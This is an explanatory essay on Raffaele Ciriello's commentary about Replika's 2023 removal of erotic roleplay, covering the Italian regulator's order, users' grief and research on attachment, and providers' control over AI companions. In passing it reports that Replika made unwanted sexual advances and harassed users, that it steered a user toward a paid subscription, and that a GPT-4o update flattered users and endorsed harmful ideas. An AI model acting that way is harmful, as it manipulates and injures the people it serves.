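# Raffaele Ciriello on Replika's 2023 removal of erotic roleplay and users' grief

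## The February 2023 change to Replika and Ciriello's comments on it

Replika is an AI companion, a chatbot meant for a lasting personal relationship with its user as a friend, partner or confidant. Luka, a San Francisco company, launched it in 2017. In February 2023, Luka stopped the chatbot from taking part in erotic roleplay, the sexual text exchanges that many paying users had made part of a romance with it. Users called the change "the lobotomy", and many said they were grieving. The change came within days of an order against Luka from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante.

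Raffaele Ciriello, who researches information systems at the University of Sydney, has commented on the episode several times since January 2024. He argues that the users' grief was real, that the maker of a companion has complete control over it, and that providers bear more responsibility than users. His arguments depend on a particular account of what Luka did in early 2023 and why. Most of what Luka did is easy to establish, but its reasons are disputed.

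### What Luka was selling

Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder and chief executive, made a chatbot in memory of a dead friend, Roman Mazurenko, by feeding their text messages into a neural network that imitated his writing. Replika grew out of that project about a year later, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. Users choose a name and gender for their Replika, design its avatar and talk to it by text or voice. At first Luka's staff wrote most of the emotional dialogue by hand. By early 2023, Kuyda told Motherboard, the technology site of Vice, AI was generating 80 to 90 percent of the conversation, and some users' conversations had become romantic.

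The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings* reports that Kuyda dated the shift toward romantic talk to about 2018. Luka considered limiting such talk even then, but dropped the idea when users said that it helped with loneliness and sadness.

Basic conversation was free. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists the price of the paid tier as $19.99 a month, about $70 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could make voice calls and set the relationship to partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. The paid tier also included erotic roleplay and "spicy selfies", suggestive pictures of the avatar that Luka used heavily in its advertising. Users told Vice that sexual talk turned up in the free version too, sometimes against their express wishes. Rob Brooks, author of a 2021 book on artificial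 intimacy, tried the free app and thought his companion was flirting with him. When he asked it about romantic feelings, he wrote in The Conversation, it told him he would have to buy a yearly subscription first.

People who were at Luka disagree about how far the company meant to sell sex. Artem Rodichev, its former head of AI, told Reuters that the company put more emphasis on sexting and roleplay once it saw that they could raise subscriptions. Kuyda disputed this. "We never promised any adult content," she told Tong (2023), in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* She conceded that Luka had briefly run advertisements for "NSFW" (not suitable for work) pictures, but did not count the pictures as sexual because the avatars were not fully naked. That distinction is weak, and PC Gamer's writer had seen Luka advertise "hot roleplay". New York Magazine's *The Man of Your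 Dreams* reports that people began using the app for sex almost at once, and that Luka then built features to suit them.

### The order from Italy

The Garante issued its order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), on 2 February 2023 and announced it the next day. It first cited press reports of tests on the app, which in its view showed concrete risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In its own checks, it found that Luka asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. Nothing blocked users who openly said they were minors. App store reviewers complained of sexually inappropriate content. The Garante also objected to Luka advertising Replika as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety, since a product that affects people's moods could increase the risk to those who are emotionally fragile.

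The legal grounds for the order were narrower than the concerns behind it. Luka's privacy policy did not explain how it used personal data, especially children's data. Luka also could not rely on a contract as its legal basis for handling children's data, because minors in Italy cannot enter into that kind of contract. The Garante therefore ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. It did not order Luka to remove erotic roleplay, in Italy or anywhere else.

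The restriction took effect as soon as Luka received the order, and the company had 20 days to report what it had done and answer the alleged infringements. Later accounts, such as Vice's and then De Freitas and colleagues', often describe the 20 days as the time Luka had to comply. The possible fine was up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns*. Luka blocked access to Replika from Italy.

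### Removal and partial return

Users were uneasy before the order. *Replika your money or your wife* (giovanh, 2023), a hostile blog post that preserves company statements, dates the first filtering of conversations to January. It also quotes Kuyda's answer late that month to users who feared for their romances: "It's an upgrade - we're not taking anything away!"

In the first days of February, Replika companions began answering sexual suggestions with scripted lines such as "let's change the subject". Brooks noted that users in all countries reported this within days of a ruling that covered only one. The filters were erratic and sometimes caught talk that had nothing to do with sex. When Vice tested the app, its Replika mostly deflected sexual messages on a Tuesday but proposed a make-out session the next day.

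Luka published no patch notes on the change. Kuyda announced "additional safety measures and filters" on Reddit without saying what they were. Users learned that erotic roleplay was "dead" from the administrator of a Facebook group, who claimed to have heard this from the company. By then, moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit were posting links to suicide hotlines. On 12 February Kuyda wrote that the filters were "here to stay". In an interview with Vice on 17 February she said that Replika's purpose had always been friendship and that Luka could not make unfiltered models safe for everyone.

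On 24 March, seven weeks after the Garante's announcement, Kuyda told users that anyone who had signed up before 1 February 2023 could switch back to the version from before the filters, as Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reported. She acknowledged that the change had been "incredibly hurtful" for many of them. People who joined later did not get this option, and Kuyda spoke of a separate romance app that Luka would develop with psychologists and relationship experts.

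On 22 June 2023, the Garante suspended its order blocking Replika in Italy, on condition that Luka add an age gate, a clearer privacy policy and other safeguards. Luka had by then promised users in Italy a paid version with romantic but no sexual content. The Garante later fined the company €5 million.

### Ciriello's statements, and his figures

Ciriello is a senior lecturer in business information systems at the University of Sydney's business school. According to his profile at the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he studies the ethical dilemmas of "sociotechnical change", with AI companions as one of his main cases, and has advised Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

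Brooks wrote the essay that The Conversation ran in February 2023. Readers may mistake it for Ciriello's because he later covered the same events there, but he did not comment there at the time. *Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship* (Ciriello, Hannon and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper of 3 January 2024, is his first dated statement. It uses Replika as its case and treats the removal of erotic roleplay as one of the conflicts to explain.

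The earliest essay of his found in The Conversation came nine months later. QOSHE, an index of newspaper columnists, lists it under 14 October 2024, and a second essay, on how humanising AI might dehumanise people, under 21 October. The first, *The AI sexbot industry is just getting started* (Ciriello, 2024), contains his most quoted remarks on the lobotomy. He spoke about it again in a late 2024 interview, which the Australian Psychological Society republished as ABC News' *APS discusses AI chatbot companions with ABC*. In June 2025 he discussed Replika with Phiddian (2025) in *AI companion apps such as Replika need more effective safety controls*, also for the ABC. His other work since then deals with AI companions more broadly: a second conference paper, *A.I., All Too Human A.I* (Ciriello, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an April 2025 essay on a rival app called Nomi, and a book on digital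 innovation that Routledge published in 2026.

The October 2024 essay makes three factual claims about the episode that need checking. One is that Replika serves "some 30 million users". The number is real, but it is a running total. Masters of Scale's *Replika is building your next friend* credits Kuyda with reaching more than 30 million users "since launching in 2017", which would include everyone who tried the app once. Counts of current users are far lower. The company told Tong in March 2023 that it had 2 million users, and that July it told Kahn (2023), in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*, that it had 2 million active users. De Freitas and colleagues put active users at 2.5 million. Ciriello's own January 2024 paper, *Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship*, gave the number as "over 10 million".

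The essay also says that over half a million users had subscribed before Luka disabled erotic roleplay. Ciriello seems to have used a later number. The company's count closest to the event, from March 2023, was 250,000 paying subscribers. Kahn reported the figure of 500,000 in July, after the partial restoration. Ciriello could be right if he means everyone who had ever paid, but he does not say so, and 250,000 is the better figure for the number of subscribers at the time.

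Ciriello's word "temporarily" is only partly accurate. The removal lasted seven weeks for people who had joined before February 2023, but Luka gave newcomers no access to the old version that spring. Explicit content returned to general sale at some point in the following two years, and Phiddian's June 2025 article describes a "romantic and sexually explicit model" that users paid to unlock. "Temporarily" fits that longer period better, but it still leaves out that Luka treated users differently depending on when they had signed up.

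### Why Luka did it

In the same essay, Ciriello says that Luka acted "fearing regulatory backlash". The ABC reporter who interviewed him in late 2024 wrote that the Italian warnings triggered the change, which may be firmer than anything Ciriello said. In 2025 he told Phiddian, "They were fearing a regulatory backlash", but he was explaining the safety controls that Replika introduced months after the Italian ruling, not the change to roleplay.

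Kuyda told Tong that the decision had nothing to do with the Italian ban or pressure from investors, and that she had felt a need to set safety and ethical standards before anyone made her. According to The Decoder, she also said that the filters had been in development long before the ruling. Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* gives an explanation closer to hers than to Ciriello's, saying that Luka turned off the sexual content because users had complained that their companions came on too strong and even became abusive. Motherboard had reported such complaints in January, before the Garante acted.

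The timing gives her version some support if giovanh is right that filtering began in January, since a company does not usually build and test a filter in a day. Her version is harder to reconcile with her promise that month that Luka was taking nothing away.

Most outside observers assumed a link between the Italian ruling and the removal. Brooks wrote that the problem "appears linked" to the ruling. The Decoder described a link as obvious, because other European regulators could have followed Italy's under the same law. De Freitas and colleagues state as fact that Luka removed the feature in response to the ruling. This adds no evidence about Luka's motive, because their study concerns what users felt, and the Reuters article they cite for the removal includes Kuyda's denial.

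Luka's own correspondence is better evidence. On 31 March 2023, a week after the restoration, the company wrote to the Garante to ask it to lift the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) summarises the letter. The steps that Luka reported "with specific reference to the Garante's decision" included limiting sexual conversations to users active as of 1 February. Luka was therefore citing part of the clean-up to the Italian regulator as a reason for leniency two weeks after Reuters published Kuyda's statement that the clean-up had nothing to do with Italy.

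This isn't proof, because a company that wants an order lifted will list everything that might help, whatever its original purpose. The letter also describes the arrangement after 24 March, so it doesn't explain why Luka filtered everybody in early February. Still, it makes "nothing to do with" hard to accept as a description of the whole affair. Ciriello's wording fits the evidence better than the ABC's. A firm can fear regulators before one of them writes to it, and Luka had reason to by January, when the press was reporting sexual replies to users who had not asked for them. Such a fear probably played some part, but the idea that the order of 2 February set off the removal is still a guess based on the timing.

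## Users' grief and what it shows about attachment

Ciriello documented the fallout from the February 2023 change. In a late 2024 interview with ABC News, he said the emotional response was unlike anything he had seen before and compared it to losing a human partner. He also recalled talk of users contemplating suicide. This is an impression he gave well over a year later, paraphrased by a reporter and not based on a count of users. Still, reports from early 2023 support much of it.

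### What users reported

Tong interviewed a user named Butterworth, who had given his Replika pink hair and a face tattoo. The chatbot named itself Lily Rose. Over three years the relationship went from friendship to romance to sexual roleplay, and the two "married" in the app. In early February, Lily Rose started rebuffing him. A feature excerpted on Longreads describes a Norwegian woman in her fifties who had also married her Replika, Max, and bought the ring in the app's store. She said Max helped her manage lifelong social anxiety, depression and panic attacks.

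Vice collected users' reactions from the days when they first heard that Replika was ending erotic roleplay. "It's like losing a best friend," one wrote. Another described crying after "a loving last conversation" with a Replika, though the app was still running. Beyond the refusals, some people complained that their Replika no longer seemed to know who they were.

The Reddit moderators who posted suicide hotlines evidently thought some members were at risk. Al-Sibai, in *Users Furious as AI Girlfriend App Suddenly Shuts Down Sexual Conversations*, also reported that some users said the change was making them suicidal. Neither fact shows how many users were at risk, and a sensible moderator would post hotlines after a handful of worrying messages.

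### Grief, anger and dependence

Ciriello states his claim most exactly in *Humanising AI could lead us to dehumanise ourselves* (2024), an essay he wrote with Angelina Ying Chen, a PhD student at Sydney. They ask what happens when a companion disappears because the user can no longer pay or the company shuts down. They answer, "While the companion may not be real, the feelings attached to it are."

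It is hard to dispute that the grief was real in the narrow sense, since someone who cries over a chatbot is really upset. The comparison with a human partner is a stronger claim, because it is about what kind of feeling users had and how strong it was.

Ciriello and Chen suggest that people may become deeply invested in a companion if they believe it truly understands them, but users can become attached without being fooled. When another companion app, Soulmate, announced that it would close, the researcher Jaime Banks heard from dozens of its users. According to Scientific American, they expressed deep grief even though they knew the chatbot wasn't a person. Banks summed up their view in words close to Ciriello's: "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

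This kind of grief is about the companion, while the anger was mostly about Luka. A subscriber who had paid for a year of erotic roleplay had reason to be angry even if he felt nothing for his Replika. The same person could feel both grief and anger. In an open letter quoted by Vice, one user complained of impersonal safety announcements and said, "We need to know you care and that you want us as customers." Some users did get refunds, but a refund resolves only part of that complaint.

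Emotional dependence means relying on a companion for emotional stability, so that losing or altering it causes distress. Grief doesn't necessarily show dependence, since people often grieve for friends they never relied on in that way. The Norwegian woman's account comes closer to dependence than most, because she used Max to cope with panic attacks. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, describes dependence between people as excessive reliance that may involve compulsive behavior and displace other sources of support. For AI companions, the review concludes that the evidence doesn't establish such a pattern as a clinical disorder, and posts written during acute distress are a poor basis for diagnosing one.

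### What Ciriello's own data add

The 2025 conference paper by Ciriello and colleagues draws on 18 interviews, 93 surveys and 166 social media posts about companions such as Replika, Character.AI and Pi. Half of the users saw the AI as a friend, 31 percent as a sexual partner and 19 percent as a counselor. The main finding is that users swing between connection and alienation. To enjoy affection that is available around the clock, they have to suppress their awareness that it is artificial. Like the Soulmate users, they knew they were confiding in something non-human.

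Ciriello had earlier told ABC News about a survey of 122 people, then under peer review. About half used their AI for friendship, roughly a third for sex or romance and 19 percent for counseling. These proportions are so close to those in the 2025 paper that both may come from one project. But 122 matches neither the paper's 93 surveys nor its combined total of 111 surveys and interviews, so the two results can't safely be treated as coming from the same sample or as independent confirmations.

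The users surveyed were in their mid-30s on average. Fifty-eight percent were men, 40 percent were married and 43 percent were single. Ciriello said that many were going through hard times or had been bereaved. Sixty-nine percent felt that the AI had affected their relationships with people, with some wanting more human contact and some less. These findings concern what people get from a companion while they have it, and are little evidence of how they react to losing it.

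### How close users felt, and what they expected to mourn

De Freitas and colleagues studied loss directly in a 2024 paper that combines surveys, experiments and an analysis of Reddit posts. A revised version, *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

The researchers first asked 101 Replika users to rate their relationship with the companion and with various people and products. Users rated closeness by choosing among seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles. Replika scored above a close friend on closeness, support and satisfaction, and only a close family member scored higher. (The abstract has "best human friend", which is stronger than the comparison in the results.) These users were committed, with 72 percent on monthly subscriptions and 37 percent calling their Replika a partner. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances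 as to apps and brands, which led the researchers to suggest that they might be more reclusive than average. For some of them, the high rating for Replika may partly reflect how little closeness they had with other people.

Not all chatbots get such ratings. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a similar survey in which ChatGPT users rated the assistant below every human relationship.

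Another survey comes closest to separating grief from annoyance over a lost product. The researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine that their Replika no longer existed, and then to do the same for a pet and for their favorite app, brand, car, voice assistant and game character. They asked about disappointment and frustration first, so that people would not use the mourning questions to vent. On a 100-point scale, expected disappointment was 75 for both Replika and a favorite app. Expected mourning was 64 for Replika, higher than for anything else except a pet, at 75. Users therefore expected to mourn Replika more than an app whose loss would disappoint them just as much.

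These scores should be discounted somewhat. Respondents rated how much they would mourn a favorite brand at 47 points, so they were using the scale generously. They were also predicting how they would feel, and the researchers had recruited them through the official Reddit and Discord channels with help from Replika's chief executive. Their average age was 51, far higher than in Ciriello's survey, so different recruitment channels may reach quite different groups of Replika users.

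More important for Ciriello, the list included no human being, so his comparison with losing a partner remains untested. The pet, the only living thing in the survey, ranked above Replika. "Akin to" is defensible if he means the kind of feeling, but these data don't support it if he means the strength.

### The Reddit posts

To study the real event, De Freitas and colleagues compared posts from Replika forums before and after 3 February 2023. They used software to sort 12,793 posts, written by 3,784 users in January and February, by tone and emotion. Before 3 February, there were 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards, there were 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day, and the negative share stayed high for nearly a month. That share did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so seasonal moods and a general dislike of updates are poor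 explanations for the increase.

Software detects grief imprecisely, so two of the researchers checked 100 posts that it had labeled sad. They found explicit sadness in 65. In 60 the user was sad about changes to the Replika, and in 40 about having lost it altogether. Those 40 posts best fit Ciriello's description. Posts labeled joyful also increased after the removal, largely because the software counted jokes, irony and fond memories of the old companion as joy.

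Anger over money was at least as visible as despair. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Posts with terms from a mental health dictionary, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of the total. Sadness was the most common negative emotion after the change, but its lead over anger was not statistically significant. Users who wanted refunds may also have been grieving, and word counts can't separate the two.

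Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the published version is larger, covering 54,861 posts and adding a second case, OpenAI's August 2025 replacement of GPT-4 with the reportedly colder GPT-5. Negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 percent among ChatGPT users. The 13 percent figure conflicts with the 2024 paper, whose daily counts work out at about 25 percent negative before Replika's change and 38 percent after. The researchers probably classified the posts differently the second time. The share of negative Replika posts clearly rose, but it either tripled or increased by half, depending on the method.

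About 20 percent of the Replika posts that expressed attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The people who wrote these posts were a much smaller share of users. De Freitas told Boles that the study captures linguistic markers, not clinical assessments, and that Reddit users are a self-selected group who are more likely to be heavy users.

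The self-selection also changed during the event. Posts per day quadrupled, from 93 to 374, so the forum's worse mood in late February partly reflected a different mix of people posting than in January. Many people presumably came to complain, while contented users had no reason to write. Ciriello told ABC News that stigma leads many users to keep their companions secret, so others may have grieved without posting. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of companion forums, describes telling the public about a relationship as a social act in which people manage an audience and an identity. On a forum where moderators have just posted suicide hotlines, users may readily adopt the language of crisis, whether they are in crisis or want Luka to listen.

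The comparison shows that something in early February upset these users, but it can't isolate the loss of roleplay as the cause, because the Italian order, the press coverage and Luka's silence all came in the same days. The dividing date may also be slightly late. If giovanh is right that filtering began in January, some of the "before" posts came from people whose companions had already changed, and the real jump was larger than the measured one.

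The ChatGPT case has a similar difficulty. Replika users reacted more strongly, which fits the app's focus on intimacy, but surprise may explain some of the difference because OpenAI had announced its update in advance and Luka had not. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which warning users before the end of an immersive AI interaction reduced their feelings of loss, particularly among the most attached users.

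### Why a missing feature could feel like a missing person

Luka removed one kind of conversation but kept the name, the avatar and the app. Users spoke of a death, which De Freitas and colleagues attribute to identity discontinuity, a user's perception that the companion is no longer the same one after an update. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) suggests why one change could have this effect. When people judge whether someone is still the same person, they give some traits far more weight than others, and traits that matter to the relationship count heavily. Ru proposes that users judge companions the same way, but presents this as a theory that no experiment has yet fully tested. It would explain why losing a companion's affection could matter more to users than a change in its appearance.

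*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* summarizes a survey conducted soon after the removal, in which users who perceived a change in the companion's identity also reported more mourning and worse mental health. This fits the idea, but it is a correlation, and upset users might be quicker to say that the companion has become someone else.

So the researchers ran an experiment with 320 users of AI companion apps. They asked some to imagine an update that left the companion as it was, and others to imagine that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Some in each group also read that they could go back to the old version. Mourning averaged 8 points out of 100 when nothing had changed, and 51 when the companion had turned cold for good. With a way back it was 39. (Offering a way back from an update that had changed nothing raised mourning from 8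 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspicious.)

The researchers had expected the option to return to the previous version to comfort people who already felt that the companion was someone else. Their later analysis suggested that it made people less likely to feel this in the first place. This is only slightly relevant to Luka's decision to restore the previous version for earlier users, because those users waited seven weeks for the offer, while participants in the experiment received it together with the bad news.

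A further experiment, with 302 users, is better evidence that users' reaction was not just anger at losing a paid feature, because no participant lost one. Mourning averaged 14 points when the companion did not change, 21 when it became better at understanding language, and 40 when it could talk to thousands more people and was "deeply in love" with over 600 of them. Participants still agreed that this last version was technically more capable.

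Random assignment lets these experiments show cause, which the Reddit posts can't. But participants only imagined the update, and their average scores were modest. Even permanent coldness brought the typical participant only to the middle of the scale. Most people in that experiment saw their companion as a friend and paid nothing for it, a very different relationship from Butterworth's three-year marriage. De Freitas told Boles he would expect Reddit users to react more extremely than the average person. The severe grief Ciriello described was probably real for a committed minority, but nobody has measured how large that minority was.

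Psychologists also disagree about whether the bond is "attachment" in the technical sense. De Freitas argues in his 2026 paper that companion users show all four accepted signs: they seek closeness, suffer when separated, turn to the companion for comfort and draw confidence from it in the rest of their lives, though he concedes that the evidence for the last is the most tentative. However, Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies which found that people can form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but that the studies fall short of showing true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

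Ciriello doesn't need the technical term "attachment", since people mourn many things that wouldn't meet the criteria for it. De Freitas, who does use the term, told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but he sees a risk that it leaves them open to emotional harm from the company's later decisions.

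## A companion that its maker can change at any time

The main lesson Ciriello drew from the February 2023 change is the risk De Freitas described, that a company's later decisions can harm users emotionally. In his October 2024 essay, he writes that the creators of virtual companions have "complete control over their behaviour" and can modify or shut down one user's partner, and millions of others, "at any moment". His brief argument is that people become attached to a companion that its maker can alter or end for everyone at once, without giving users a say. Anyone who is attached therefore depends on the maker's decisions, whatever the reasons for them.

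The grief users felt in 2023 supports the first step of the argument, at least for a committed minority of them. The rest depends on how complete the control is.

### How far the control goes

Replika's unwanted advances and erratic filters showed that Luka did not control each message the chatbot wrote. If "complete control" meant that the maker decides everything a companion says, the episode would be evidence against Ciriello's claim.

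Lange (2026), a philosopher in Munich, makes the claim more carefully in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*. Lange uses "constitutive control" for a combination of three powers held by someone outside the relationship: to determine how the companion responds, to change this without the companion's consent or resistance, and to end its existence as a continuing character. The company sets the limits within which the companion improvises, so it doesn't need to predict any particular reply. Luka had all three powers in February 2023, even though its filters worked badly.

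Lange argues that no outsider can set a person's duties and hours, dismiss them and also change their temperament. Parents who hire a nanny can do the first two, but if they dislike her temperament, they have to find someone else. Luka could change a Replika companion's temperament and keep its name, face and shared history with the user.

Users shape their companions, but only while the company lets them. Ciriello imagines a customer paying to have an AI wife's "envy module" switched off, or deleting her and starting again.

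Parties other than the maker can sometimes change a companion too. Lange mentions in a footnote that a companion usually combines several components, such as a language model, filters and a memory system, and that different companies may supply them. If an app maker rents its model, a supplier's update could therefore change its companions. Regulators can also intervene, as the Garante did when its order led Luka to block Replika in Italy. The maker's control is complete only in relation to the user, who can't stop any of these parties.

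Ciriello presents a company's power to change a companion at any time as a danger, but the company also needs that power to repair a companion that does harm. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, led the chatbot to flatter users and endorse harmful ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Understanding Human Companionship with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review of research on Replika, Ekandjo cites reports of anxiety and trauma among people the app had sexually harassed. Those people needed Luka to be able to change Replika quickly and for everyone. It is therefore easier to object to a company using this power without answering to the people affected than to object to the power itself.

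### Confidences, payments and closures

Ciriello adds that companion systems "read everything users say" to tailor later conversations and advertising. He doesn't name the companies that use conversations for advertising, and the point may apply less to Luka, which sold subscriptions. But any chatbot has to process a message to answer it and store it to remember it. Lange notes that providers may also see conversations through logs, moderation and training. He reports that Character.AI's terms give the company permanent rights over what users write, including intimate disclosures, even after they delete their accounts. Users who leave such a service in protest at an update therefore can't take back what they disclosed.

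A week after the sexbot essay, Ciriello and Chen raised the possibility that a user could no longer pay or that a company could close. Because basic conversation on Replika was free, a subscriber who stopped paying would lose the romance but keep the companion. The February filters had a similar effect on everyone.

Closing a companion down is more final than changing it. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, call this risk "vulnerability to product sunsetting", where "sunsetting" is the industry's word for ending support. A digital companion needs servers and software that someone has to pay for, and it usually can't move to another company's platform. Their examples predate today's chatbots. In 2013 the games company Electronic Arts closed Pet Society, and players who were still looking after their virtual pets protested online. When Sony stopped repairing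 its AIBO robot dogs, mourners in Japan held ceremonies for them. AIBO's owners were better off than Replika's users in one way, because they kept the dog and Sony could not change its personality overnight.

Knox and colleagues hypothesize that a sudden closure could cause depression, or contribute to suicide where people had relied on a companion for support, and they leave this for others to test. They also see harm in companions that never end. In about 2022, one Replika user wrote that they had begun to worry about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it, and had stopped talking to it for a day or so. The researchers think that a well-designed ending, such as a companion that gradually needs its user less, could spare people this kind of guilt. If they are right, closures do harm mostly because companies impose them abruptly.

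### The tensions in the January 2024 paper

Before he wrote the essay, Ciriello had already examined company control in *Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship*, written with Oliver Hannon, Angelina Ying Chen and Emmanuelle Vaast. They used dialectical inquiry, a method that looks for opposing forces in a situation and examines how they conflict. According to Ekandjo, they analysed 118 documents: 93 social media posts, 13 news articles, nine academic studies and three press releases from Replika. Such documents are useful for finding out what people were arguing about, but they can't show how many users held each view, and here too the people who post are a self-selected group.

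Knox and colleagues quote a common definition of companionship from the paper: a supportive bond between two individuals who give each other a lasting sense of care. This definition includes only the two companions, but much of the trouble at Replika came from a third party, the company that makes the chatbot.

The first of the three tensions the paper names, the *Companionship-Alienation Irony*, is that people who turn to an AI companion because they are isolated may end up feeling alienated by it. Ciriello and colleagues focused on this in their 2025 paper, which describes users having to suppress their awareness that the affection was artificial. The scripted refusals of February 2023 must have made that difficult, since users who had gone to Replika for comfort were now reading the same stock line as everyone else.

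Ekandjo describes the *Autonomy-Control Paradox* as balancing users' freedom against the provider's responsibility. Erotic roleplay is an obvious example. Adults had paid for it and wanted to decide for themselves, while Luka was responsible for an app that did not check ages and made advances to people who did not want them. This is the tension closest to the later essay, but it is more even-handed because it includes the company's duty to exercise control, whereas Ciriello's remarks on the "lobotomy" in the essay mention only the company's power to do so.

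The *Utility-Ethicality Dilemma* is the conflict between a profit-driven business model and principles such as privacy, justice and wellbeing. Luka charged for romance and advertised "spicy selfies". The customers who paid for a partner had the most to lose when Luka removed erotic roleplay.

Researchers had worried about the company's control over the companion before Ciriello and his co-authors wrote about it, and the events of 2023 made that worry visible to people who had never had it. According to Ekandjo, Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 Replika users for a 2021 study and observed that people may believe they are dealing directly with the AI when the provider actually governs the relationship.

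### Control, vulnerability and the end of GPT-4o

Ciriello claims that users are vulnerable to the company whether or not they feel vulnerable. Luka had the same power over users who never thought about it and who may have felt safe until February 2023, so a survey in which nobody felt vulnerable would not refute him.

If a survey found that users who were more aware of the company's control also felt more vulnerable, the correlation would fit Ciriello's argument but wouldn't show whether one caused the other. People who already feel vulnerable may be quicker to notice the company's control, or an upsetting update could make users both more aware of that control and more vulnerable.

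OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 is a useful later comparison, although Ciriello does not appear to have commented on it. The company presented GPT-5 as more capable and less sycophantic. Lin (2025), in *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, reports that many users praised the new model as more professional, while others expressed profound grief. As at Replika, one decision changed the companion for everyone, but OpenAI had not sold ChatGPT as a romantic partner. Evidently, people can come to depend on a company's decisions in this way even without advertising that invites them to.

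A study of the backlash, described in The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, distinguishes two reactions that Ciriello combines. Users who wrote about having no choice in the switch were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment, but no more likely to express grief. Language of grief or attachment appeared in 13.6, 17.1 and 12.9 percent of posts in the three groups compared, which differed in how strongly the writers presented the change as forced on them.

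The sample was small, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds, users' lack of a say explains their anger better than it explains their grief. A company that consulted its users before each update might then face fewer protests but cause just as much grief.

Switching providers would not have helped everyone either. A few users considered moving to a competitor such as Google's Gemini, but one wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

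### Is this different from any other software?

Companies change and discontinue online products all the time, and customers who dislike the result can complain or leave. Some Replika users saw the removal of erotic roleplay this way. One compared it to the game *Grand Theft Auto* removing guns or cars, a remark that the sociologists Hanson and Bolthouse used in the title of their 2024 study of Reddit discussions. On this view, Luka spoiled a product, and describing the change in terms of power over a relationship doesn't help explain what was wrong with it.

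Lange objects to a company keeping complete control over a product while designing it to encourage the expectations people have of a friend or partner. He accepts that control alone is not the problem. A novelist has complete control over a character whom readers love, and nobody thinks this is wrong. People who rely on an office program are disappointed when it doesn't work, but people who rely on a companion come to expect commitment, and an answer when it treats them badly. The companion can't give that answer, because the company made the change and is not part of the conversation.

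He compares this to a financial firm that scripts every expression of personal concern its advisers make. Clients come to trust their adviser and tell her about their fears and families. The firm can't excuse itself by saying it never formally promised anything, because it set out to produce that trust and profited from it. For the same reason, Lange thinks a disclaimer in the terms of service would not help a companion company. He thinks users' knowledge that they are talking to an AI would not help the company either, since the design encourages them to respond as if that did not matter.

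This last step is less secure than the rest because Lange infers what users expect largely from how companies design the product, and users' expectations differ. The user who thought of *Grand Theft Auto* apparently expected a feature. But Hanson and Bolthouse also found users who called the removal a betrayal, a word that makes little sense for a change to a spreadsheet. The survey also suggests that users saw Replika as more than software, since they expected to mourn it more than a favorite app even though both losses would disappoint them equally. So the objection succeeds against an argument based only on "complete control", which companies have over most online software, but it fails for users who had formed the kind of bond that Luka was selling.

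Lange also describes a companion to which his argument would not apply. It would run on the user's own machine, under settings only the user could change. The maker's control therefore results from how companies choose to supply companions, not from the technology itself.

### Whether users have power after all

Luka restored the earlier version for existing users after seven weeks, which seems to contradict the claim that users have no say. They had posted about the change, asked for refunds and talked to reporters, and Kuyda admitted that the change had hurt them. This probably had some effect on her decision.

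Lange answers that a reversal is another use of the same power, because the company makes another product decision and users must again accept the result. He adds that in a public apology, a company addresses people as customers and can't repair the relationship that the update damaged. That seems too strict a description of Kuyda's message, in which she acknowledged the hurt as well as the loss of a paid feature. But his main point holds, because Luka chose the date of the restoration and decided who would qualify.

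Replika's users had influence as a large group of paying customers. A single user whose companion changed in a way nobody else minded would have had none. This kind of influence can also be temporary. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users soon after the August 2025 protests, then retired it in February 2026 despite renewed objections. Fortune (2026) reports that some of these users complained that the newer model's guardrails discouraged the kind of relationship they had had with GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had listened to people who missed the old model's warmth, and it offered them a "friendly" style and settings for warmth and enthusiasm instead of GPT-4o.

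## Who is responsible: marketing, providers and regulation

Ciriello thinks companion companies have a financial reason to misuse their control. In June 2025 he told Phiddian that Replika's business model gives it "all the incentives to get users hooked and dependent". Luka charges for romance, so it earns the most from users who want the most from their companion.

It is plausible that Luka designed Replika to make people dependent, but its prices alone can't show this. Luka earns more from monthly subscribers the longer they stay, but nothing more from users who have paid for lifetime access, however attached they become. In February 2023 it also took a paid feature away from its most committed customers, which would be odd if it cared only about keeping them dependent. Luka's former head of AI linked the company's emphasis on sexting to subscriptions, and this account, though disputed,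 is better evidence for Ciriello.

### The slogan and the safety controls

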